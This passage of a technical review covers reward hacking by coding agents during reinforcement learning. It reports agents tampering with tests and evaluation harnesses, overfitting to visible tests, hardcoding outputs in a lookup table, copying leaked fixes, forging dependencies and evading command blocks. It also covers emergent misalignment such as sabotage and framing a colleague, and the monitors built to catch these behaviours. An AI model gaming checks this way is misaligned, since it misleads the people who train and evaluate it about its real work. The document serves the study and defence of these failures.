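Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%). With the same prompt and tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8% over three runs. The proportion of exploitable tasks therefore depends on the model as well as the tests. A designer who audits a training set with last year's model will underestimate how many tasks this year's model can exploit.

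Some of these exploits may be harmless, since two correct fixes can differ on inputs that nobody cares about. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs described in the issue. The tasks also come from only two projects, Astropy and Django. The attackers were told to cheat, whereas an agent in training has to discover exploits itself. In two more collections of accepted training patches, Rajan's model reviewers judged 5.4% and 2.3% to be wrong fixes, below the 6.9% in the collection described earlier.

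The audit also shows that automated checks can mislead. When the attacker did not see the reference fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were the reference fix itself, because the shortest way to pass the tests was to solve the problem. A model judge classified the loopholes in seven exploitable tasks as closed by new tests, but running the tests showed that they closed the loopholes in only one task.

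### How often agents do it in training

*The Verification Horizon* reports how often one of the Qwen team's models behaved suspiciously during training. The team had removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then checked the commands, file edits and network accesses in each rollout.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Rollouts with this behaviour that passed |
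|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| *All rollouts* | | *60.0%* |

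The labels mark behaviour that could let an agent cheat, but they don't prove that it did, since programmers also search a project's history for good reasons. Only rollouts with one of the two kinds of lookup passed more often than average. The Qwen team infers that cleaning the environment removed much of the benefit of the other behaviours.

Those behaviours can still do harm. Agents overfitted to visible tests in 30% of rollouts, and 51.6% of those rollouts passed. These passing rollouts made up 15.5% of all rollouts and about a quarter of all those that passed. Training reinforced each of them unless every rollout in its group had passed.

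A low average can also hide a real advantage, because agents may cheat mainly on hard tasks. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones:

| Tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Overfitted attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All | 82 of 140 (59%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

Overfitting works better on both easy and hard tasks, even though it looks worse overall. Group-relative training compares attempts at the *same* task, so it would reinforce the overfitting. The Qwen team's figures aren't broken down by difficulty, so this may not have happened in its training. But *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that models looked for a leaked answer rarely on easy problems and more often on hard ones.

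### Monitoring the whole rollout

The final patch doesn't show where the agent got it, so the Qwen team added a monitor that checks the whole rollout for patterns such as opening the original pull request or requesting the contents of a later commit. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, training penalizes individual tokens, which can discourage the search without discouraging everything else the agent did. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's patterns.

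The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. These are the averages, with the totals added:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, flagged by the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell by 7.7 points. A developer looking only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although over 40% of its passes were suspect. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high while the clean rate dropped sharply.

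The 20-point gain in clean solutions is less certain than it looks, because the monitor used in training was also used to classify solutions as clean. If the trained agent learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, the table would count those solutions as clean. About a third of the monitored model's clean passes would have to be undetected cheating to cancel the gain, assuming the other model had none. That seems like a lot, but we can't rule it out from the table.

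The comparison is also unfair to the unmonitored model because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without the answer if it hadn't found it first. Comparing the two models' ordinary pass rates in an environment where neither can reach the answers would avoid both problems. Cursor reports that its own Composer 2.5 dropped from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor restricted the evaluation environment for coding agents.

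A monitor can also be too strict. Gui counts ordinary browsing of a project's full history as honest work, and a maintainer may need that history to find out why a piece of code exists. If the penalty taught an agent to avoid the history, the agent could become worse at maintenance even though the monitor flagged it less often.

### Removing the answer and keeping the habit

Xiaomi puts more of its effort into the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* describes removing build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that might contain the solution, along with all later commits. Xiaomi also blocks access to published fixes and uses prompts to instruct the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on examples of the model's own earlier cheating, corrected so that the model recognises the faulty reasoning and returns to the task.

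Xiaomi then had a "hack agent" attack the environments. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training, and each round of cleaning exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could find no more. During the main training run, a grader set the reward to zero for rollouts that had demonstrably used a leaked or outside answer. Such rollouts stayed below 2% throughout.

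Gui's experiment suggests that this figure misses part of the problem. Eight models, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, worked on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. The environment had no network access and no later project history, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model searched for one. They usually started with legitimate work. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then looked for deleted data that might still be recoverable, then searched the rest of the disk. MiMo-V2.6-Flash did some of this searching on at least four tasks.

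The two results are compatible because Xiaomi counts only rollouts that depended on an outside answer. An agent that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task has not used one, so it earns its full reward. GLM-5.3-Flash did exactly this in one of Gui's runs, working out a video-decoder fix by analysis after every search had failed. In training, the update would reinforce the whole rollout, including the failed searches. Penalising the search itself, as the Qwen team does, would avoid this. (Gui also cites a post by the evaluation company Vals.ai whose title claims that two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If so, Xiaomi's hack agent missed a great deal.)

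Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it without access to the models' training. Gui's definition is also broad. Its most serious category includes listing the system's installed libraries, which a programmer fixing a low-level bug might well do.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception among the models Gui tested. Its only flagged action was a reasonable one on a build problem. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but good behavior in one environment is weak evidence about behavior in another, and other findings contradict this conclusion. Cursor had an auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting to see whether it had retrieved a known answer. According to Gui's summary, Cursor found that one leading model had recovered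 the published fix in most of its successes, and this appears to be the same model. Perhaps it takes an answer that is easy to reach but doesn't search for one. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, also cites a METR finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks.

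### Exploiting a quality grader

An agent can also fool a code-quality grader without tampering with anything. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages, using a grader that read the code and looked at screenshots. The models learned to write increasingly long styling and script code because this raised their scores. Output length stayed stable when the grader instead operated the page in a browser and judged the results. By contrast, the models trained with REAL on quality alone produced empty code.

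The most detailed measurements of how rubrics fail come from medical and scientific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one grader and checked the results with three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected.

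With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of the model's apparent gains that came from satisfying the grader wrongly rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The usual accuracy test might not have led a designer to expect this. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and falsely approved only about 10%. But that test covered all the criteria on an untrained model's answers. Training then rewarded higher-scoring answers, and exploiting the grader's mistakes is among the easiest ways to raise a score.

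Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false approvals into three groups of similar size: the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer didn't include, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders.

A grader could make each of these mistakes with code. Suppose the criterion for the invoice export is "reuses the existing code for formatting dates and amounts". If Patch B calls the existing date function but copies the code for amounts, a careless grader would give it full credit. The grader might also accept a code comment as evidence that the export uses the shared formatter, without checking whether it does.

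Even an accurate grader can reward worse work if the rubric leaves something out. The three judges compared answers from the original model with answers from the model after medical training with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

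The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics. The final judges were also models, and each setup had only one training run.

Maintainability depends heavily on what a patch leaves out, such as duplicate code, needless options and changes to unrelated files. If the result carries over to code, a rubric that mostly asks for tests, comments and error handling would produce bloated patches even when the grader applies it perfectly. FrontierCode limits the number of changed lines and files, which is one protection against this.

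Other researchers have tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a more expensive judge's scores rose and then fell while the training grader's scores kept rising. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that a fixed template no longer works reliably. Dropping criteria can't help with a fault that no criterion mentions, however, so if the rubric never refers to duplication, patch B is never penalized for it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader to study how a model comes to exploit them.

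### The habits that remain in the code

Xiaomi also compared agents trained on tests alone with agents trained with a grader that ranked their passing patches by quality. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agents trained on tests alone increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might never occur, exposed more functions to other modules than necessary, suppressed errors and relaxed input checks. Each habit slightly improves the chance of passing an unknown test, and a reward based only on tests doesn't penalize it, though none of these habits is cheating in the way that patch C is.

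Some of these habits cause trouble later. In CodeThread, a change to input checks or error handling was the clearest sign in the code that the next task would fail. Training on tests alone may therefore encourage changes that hurt later work, although nobody has followed the same patches from training to later tasks.

Xiaomi's grader compares all the rollouts on a task and ranks the passing patches by the suitability of the approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the project. It then moves some of the positive advantage from the weaker passes to the better ones:

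A′_i = λ f_i A_i for passing patches

f_i is a quality factor between 0 and 1, and λ is chosen to keep the total positive advantage the same. In the original group of four patches, subtracting the mean gives A, B and C an advantage of 0.25 each and D −0.75. If the grader gives the three passing patches, A, B and C, factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, λ is about 1.71 and their advantages become 0.43, 0.21 and 0.11. D stays at −0.75 regardless of its code quality.

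Xiaomi says the agents trained this way wrote smaller, more precise patches that were easier to maintain, but it gives no figures and bases the claim on its own audits. Patch C keeps a positive advantage unless the grader classes it as cheating, so training would still reinforce it, though less strongly.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

More worryingly, an agent trained in exploitable environments may learn something broader than coding tricks. Anthropic raised this possibility in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Emergent misalignment" means that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated situations.

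In the Anthropic experiment, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers gave a model knowledge of several reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on artificial documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked, and tested it on unrelated scenarios. Yudelson and Ivanov summarize that the model became consistently misaligned, and that its behaviour included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims.

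Three measures reportedly worked in Anthropic's experiment: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. The main limit is that outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and the training environments are Anthropic's own. Claude also reportedly found few hacks without the documents or prompts, which makes it harder to know how often the same thing would happen in ordinary training.

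Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In most runs where the prompt described the hacks, the models learned to use them despite an instruction not to. When training documents described the hacks instead, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest average misalignment rate in the document setting was 12.8% over six tests, for a version of Olmo 7B. Most of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%, while the other five tests averaged about 2.4%. The model's increase was also not clearly significant compared with a version trained without working hacks, which had itself become slightly more misaligned. For two other models, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement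 learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect. In a later discussion, Golechha and colleagues agreed that their results on inoculation prompting were too noisy to conclude much from.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discover exploits during training. Both learned to hack and also hacked more in new environments, especially ones that involved coding or had an obvious scoring rule. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

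The models didn't seem to have learned a general drive for reward either. In a new environment, they often tried the first exploit that came to mind and gave up if it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks and some readiness to use them, though they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more consistent. They rule out the explanation that these models can't become misaligned, because both did after fine-tuning on bad examples.

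How far reward hacking spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, after similar fine-tuning, hacking spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

The spread of hacking to new coding tasks is the better-supported risk, and it is reason enough to fix an exploitable reward. Telling the agent not to cheat is a weak substitute. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a severe warning partway through training, hacking dropped briefly and then returned because training still rewarded it.

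### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as agents improve, so the checks have to keep changing too. The team's own training partly supports this, since reviewers kept finding new shortcuts to add to the monitor. MIRI notes that when the team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rajan's audit is the clearest evidence, because the tests stayed the same and the newer attacker exploited more than twice as many tasks as the older one.

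The theoretical argument is weaker. *The Verification Horizon* says that continued optimisation towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, but it cites Skalse and colleagues, who say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about how all programs behave. But a reward designer only has to judge particular changes to particular projects, which can be much easier.

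Some fixed checks have also held up so far. The share of false approvals from Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader didn't rise during training. In Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, the share of wrongly accepted solutions didn't grow over 400 steps. Rajan's attacking agents failed to exploit any of 61 tasks in a science benchmark. Xiaomi trains security agents to reproduce known bugs, and checks that the program crashes with the right type of error in the right place. This check specifies almost everything the task requires, so it leaves little room for a false pass. A maintainability rubric can't be that complete, so it will probably need revising sooner.

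However, none of these experiments followed a fixed reward through several generations of stronger agents. The Qwen team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so its results can't show how much the updates contributed. A proper test would also train an agent with the first version of the monitor, unchanged, and repeat the comparison with more capable models. People not involved in the training would then judge samples of the passing patches. If the unchanged monitor's errors grew with each generation while the updated one's stayed level, the Qwen team would be right. If both stayed level, a good fixed reward would be enough for that kind of task.

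## Checking whether training has overfitted to its tasks

An agent can overfit to its training tasks without cheating, and its training reward will rise just as it would if the agent had become a better programmer. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to test the agent under different conditions and see whether the improvement remains.

### Changing one condition at a time

A check for overfitting should use the gain, which is the trained model's score minus the same model's score before training. The trained model's score alone can mislead because the new tasks may be harder. Suppose training raises an agent's score from 40% to 60% on held-out tasks from the training projects, and the trained agent solves 45% of tasks in new projects. If the untrained agent solves 30% of the tasks in new projects, the gain there is 15 points, compared with 20 on the training projects, so most of the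 learning carried over. If the untrained agent solves 44%, the gain is 1 point and almost none of the learning carried over.

Each row of this table changes one condition and leaves the rest as they were in training.

| What the evaluator changes | What a smaller gain suggests |
|---|---|
| New tests for the same tasks | The agent fits its code to the tests it can see or guess |
| The same kinds of request in new repositories | It learned facts about the training projects |
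| Tasks published after the training data, from the same projects if possible | It remembers old fixes or looks them up |
| The same tasks in another harness | It depends on particular tool names, edit commands or prompts |
| Tasks that take many more steps | It learned to finish short jobs but loses track of long ones |
| A quality measure that training did not use | It learned what the training grader scores highly |

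Running every row takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator can start by changing several conditions at once. If the gain persists, as it did when Liufu and colleagues changed both the harness and the tasks, the conditions don't need to be tested separately. If the gain shrinks, restoring one condition at a time will show which changes reduced it.

A small drop in the gain from one task set to another is weak evidence of overfitting. With 500 tasks in each set and pass rates near 50%, each set's pass rates before and after training have standard errors of about 2.2 points, and the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An apparent drop from 20 points to 15 could therefore be noise.

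Harnesses also affect scores for reasons unrelated to overfitting. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the same 642 tasks in three harnesses. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling. Before blaming training for a drop between two harnesses, an evaluator therefore needs the untrained model's score in both.

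### Tests that combine what the visible tests check separately

New tests for the same task are most informative when they use the program differently from the visible ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks this way, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, and improves its program over many rounds. The visible tests check each feature singly, while the held-out tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. The measure of overfitting is the gap between the two pass rates:

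gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to write an SQL database. The visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. One agent wrote a separate handler for each feature and passed all of them. But its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, so a query that joined employees to departments and grouped them by department failed. The program passed 35% of the held-out tests, which makes the gap 100 − 35 = 65 points. (This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points.)

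An agent writing a C compiler left an even larger gap, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that chose between versions kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning on those tests would also have given the table a higher reward.

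Long tasks had the worst gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

Weaker models also had larger average gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rather than by size. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences appeared only on the held-out ones. Even the strongest models had a gap. With Claude Code, it was about 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods.

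Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. This seems too strong, since a gap can also arise because combining features is harder than implementing them separately. When they made some combination tests visible, the average gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision without using SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a test collection that contains only valid programs. This is a kind of overfitting, but to that collection rather than to SpecBench's visible tests. A gap therefore shows that the visible score is too high, but doesn't identify the cause.

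A reward designer can usefully compare the gap before training with the gap after it. If the gap widens, training has taught the agent to fit visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested finished models, so their figures don't show how any particular training run changed the gap.

*EvilGenie* found that on short problems, held-out tests added very little to a model judge's ability to detect reward hacking, presumably because a reader can easily spot a hard-coded answer in a short program. Held-out tests can also be too narrow. One wrong patch that Rajan collected passed the hidden tests of a repaired benchmark by using a table of the 16 queries in those tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

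### One training run on six outside benchmarks

Surge AI's training run tests several of the other conditions. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. A thousand were changes to repositories, and in the other 700 the agent worked at a command line to produce a specified result. The reward gave partial credit for requested behaviour and nothing to a patch that broke an existing test. They then compared the model before and after training:

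| Benchmark | Difference from training | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Same kind of task | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Larger features; newer | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Untrained harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder; newer | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
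| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Work lasting hours; untrained harness; newer | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, from system administration to scientific computing. In SWE-Marathon, the agent builds complete systems. Experts estimate that some of these would take a person up to 400 hours.

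Three of the six intervals include zero, but the pooled gain is 7.0 points (interval 3.0 to 11.0), counting the two related Terminal-Bench versions once. The gain is also significant on the newer benchmarks alone (p = 0.004). These came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, so the model can't have learned the benchmarks' tasks during this training.

The evidence about harnesses is more limited. Training used a simple loop that gives the agent only a command line, and four of the benchmarks ran in a similar one. The two unfamiliar harnesses were Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Claude Code, on SWE-Marathon. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain is the difference between solving one task and solving five. No benchmark ran in both a familiar and an unfamiliar harness, so the experiment can't show whether changing the harness reduced the gain.

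For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mehta and colleagues took the pre-training score from a public leaderboard rather than from their own run. The two can differ noticeably, as they did on DeepSWE, where the untrained model's public score was 31.0% but Mehta and colleagues measured 26.5%. They used the higher public figure for DeepSWE, which makes the gain in the table smaller. A similar 4.5-point difference on Terminal-Bench would not account for the whole 14.6-point gain.

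Mehta and colleagues also checked that no training task overlaps with a benchmark task, which is a weaker condition than using different repositories. SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks come from only 11 repositories, so the interval for its score, which is calculated as if the tasks were independent, probably understates the uncertainty about performance on other projects.

Surge AI sells training tasks, so it has an interest in the result. Mehta and colleagues made it harder to pick favourable results by deciding in advance to use the final version of the model and by not tuning anything on the benchmarks. They say these six benchmarks were the only ones they tried. But they did only one training run and one evaluation run per benchmark, and they didn't compare their training set with another. The experiment therefore can't show that expert-written tasks work better than automatically generated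 ones.

None of the benchmarks measures maintainability. The trained model took fewer steps (the median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE), but an agent can also save steps by copying a function instead of finding a way to reuse it. To measure maintainability, an evaluator could take the tasks that both models solve, have reviewers compare the patches without knowing which model wrote them, and make the same follow-up changes to each patch.

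### What the trained model did differently

Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of rollouts, focusing on tasks that only the trained model solved. They found four recurring failures in the untrained model and linked each improvement to a property of the tasks or the reward.

| Before training | After training | Property that favours the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a stated requirement | Carried every requirement through to the final review | Each requirement has its own checks and earns partial credit |
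| Tested only the cases its code already handled | Took its test cases from the specification | The agent can't see the grading tests |
| Broke existing behaviour | Noted what had to stay the same before editing | One regression removes the whole reward |
| Checked its result against a wrong assumption | Built an independent check | The agent has no reference solution |

In one task, the agent had to add default parameter values to a programming language, for both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model implemented them only for unnamed functions and tested only those. The trained model began with the specification's example of a named function, then tried several other forms.

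Another task was to write a two-dimensional physics solver without reference results. The untrained model treated the problem as one-dimensional, then checked its solver against data that relied on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, derived the input that would produce it, and tested its solver on that input. The test exposed an instability before the model submitted the code.

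The reward plausibly encourages agents to test the actual requirement. An agent that does so catches more of its own mistakes, so its patch passes more hidden checks than the other patches in its group. Because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, training reinforces the testing along with the fix.

However, no comparison run tested it, and hidden tests and missing reference solutions are also common in other coding environments. Reading mainly the newly solved tasks also guarantees that the trained model will look better. Its net gain of 35 tasks on SWE-bench Pro could be, for example, 80 new successes minus 45 new failures, and reading those failures would show what training made worse.

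The same group reports that training another agent on office work, with no software tasks, raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. This agent started from a much lower score, so the two agents' gains aren't directly comparable. Still, the result fits Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that the first agent learned a way of finishing work rather than facts about programming. It also suggests that many different rewards could teach this, so the details of the reward may matter less.

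### Scores that rise because the answer is available

An outside benchmark can overstate an agent's skill if the agent already knows the solutions or can find them. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined one agent's SWE-bench successes in 2024. The solution had leaked in about a third of them, for instance through the issue text, and in almost another third the patch had passed only weak tests. Removing these cases lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

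Newer agents can look up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* details the Cursor audit that Gui summarised. The auditing model classed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as retrieving the known fix. Usually, the agent had found the merged change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word.

Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original successes used retrieved fixes, those successes contributed about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14. So Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix, assuming that its other successes were unaffected.

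Dan and colleagues found much the same with another frontier model. It had copied published fixes on 351 solved tasks, but it still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. An audit of lookups therefore overstates how far the score is inflated, and a second run in a sealed environment measures the inflation better.

Looking up fixes can distort comparisons between models even more than it distorts individual scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led the earlier Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment and by 6.0 in the restricted one, so more than half of its lead depended on access to the history or the web. The same could happen between two versions of one model if training makes the agent more inclined to search for fixes, because the measured gain would include the fixes it found. Mehta and colleagues don't report checking their evaluation runs for this.

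Part of the drop Cursor measured may come from agents losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt. Cursor also sells a model that competes with Claude, but its own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the analysis more credible.

Cursor's restrictions may also let an agent get a fix from a package registry. The agent in Xiaomi's report that copied a fix from a later release of pytest did so by installing a package. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model during the attempt, then apply its patch to a fresh copy of the project and test it there. Testing there matters because some agents that couldn't download a dependency forged one, and the forgeries passed in the agents' own environment but failed in the fresh copy.

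Agentic benchmarks commonly expose their solutions. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four in its evaluation did so, through leftover history or web search. The developers removed the leftover history, searched their own runs for these forms of cheating and found no significant amount.

Sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix. OpenAI gave contamination as a reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, and *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) raises the same concern about its 500 issues. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes in their repaired benchmark are older than the models they tested. The best model solved 99.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which also leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

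Memorized code is less of a problem when measuring the gain from training than when measuring a single score. The model had already read the same public code before this training, so what it remembers raises its scores both before and after. The gain is inflated only if training makes the model better at using what it remembers, which could happen when tests require a name that the issue never mentions.

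### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether a genuine gain means that the agent has learned a skill it can use elsewhere, or that it more reliably produces solutions it could already find occasionally.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, support the first view. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

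In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its per-step accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning transferred to changed rules, although the gain in the card game was small and neither task involved code.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each test problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

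Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 60% chance of solving each of six of them and no chance of solving the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four problems that the original could. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could also solve almost every problem the trained models solved, and were already likely to produce the trained models' answers. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, extended the range of problems the model could solve.

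When a model makes many attempts at a coding problem, a wrong program can also pass weak tests by chance. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 will pass. Yue and colleagues argue that passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible, but that depends on how thorough the tests are. Their programming problems were short and self-contained. They suggest that a model might get past the limit if it trains through many rounds of interaction with an environment, as coding agents do.

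The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Chu and colleagues compared two training methods on tasks whose rules had changed, while Yue and colleagues compared a trained model with the model it started from. Training could make an agent more reliable at something it could already do, and the agent could stay more reliable when the rules change.

Mehta and colleagues' results fit this reading, because the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The rise from 0 to 5 of 66 tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 4 looks more like a new ability, but one run isn't enough to establish that. If the untrained model had a 2% chance of solving each task, it would still solve none of the 66 in about a quarter of runs. Running it 50 or 100 times on the five tasks the trained model solved would help show whether the ability is new.

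Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models. The new solutions may well have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the examples so that fine-tuning transfers better too. If that works in general, some of the advantage that Chu and colleagues measured comes from the choice of examples rather than the algorithm.

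Higher reliability is worth having whichever side is right, but a fall in pass@k is a warning that the agent's solutions are becoming more alike. This also matters for maintainability, because if training leaves an agent that always copies code, as in patch B, choosing the cleanest of eight sampled patches can no longer find patch A.

### How variety and difficulty affect overfitting

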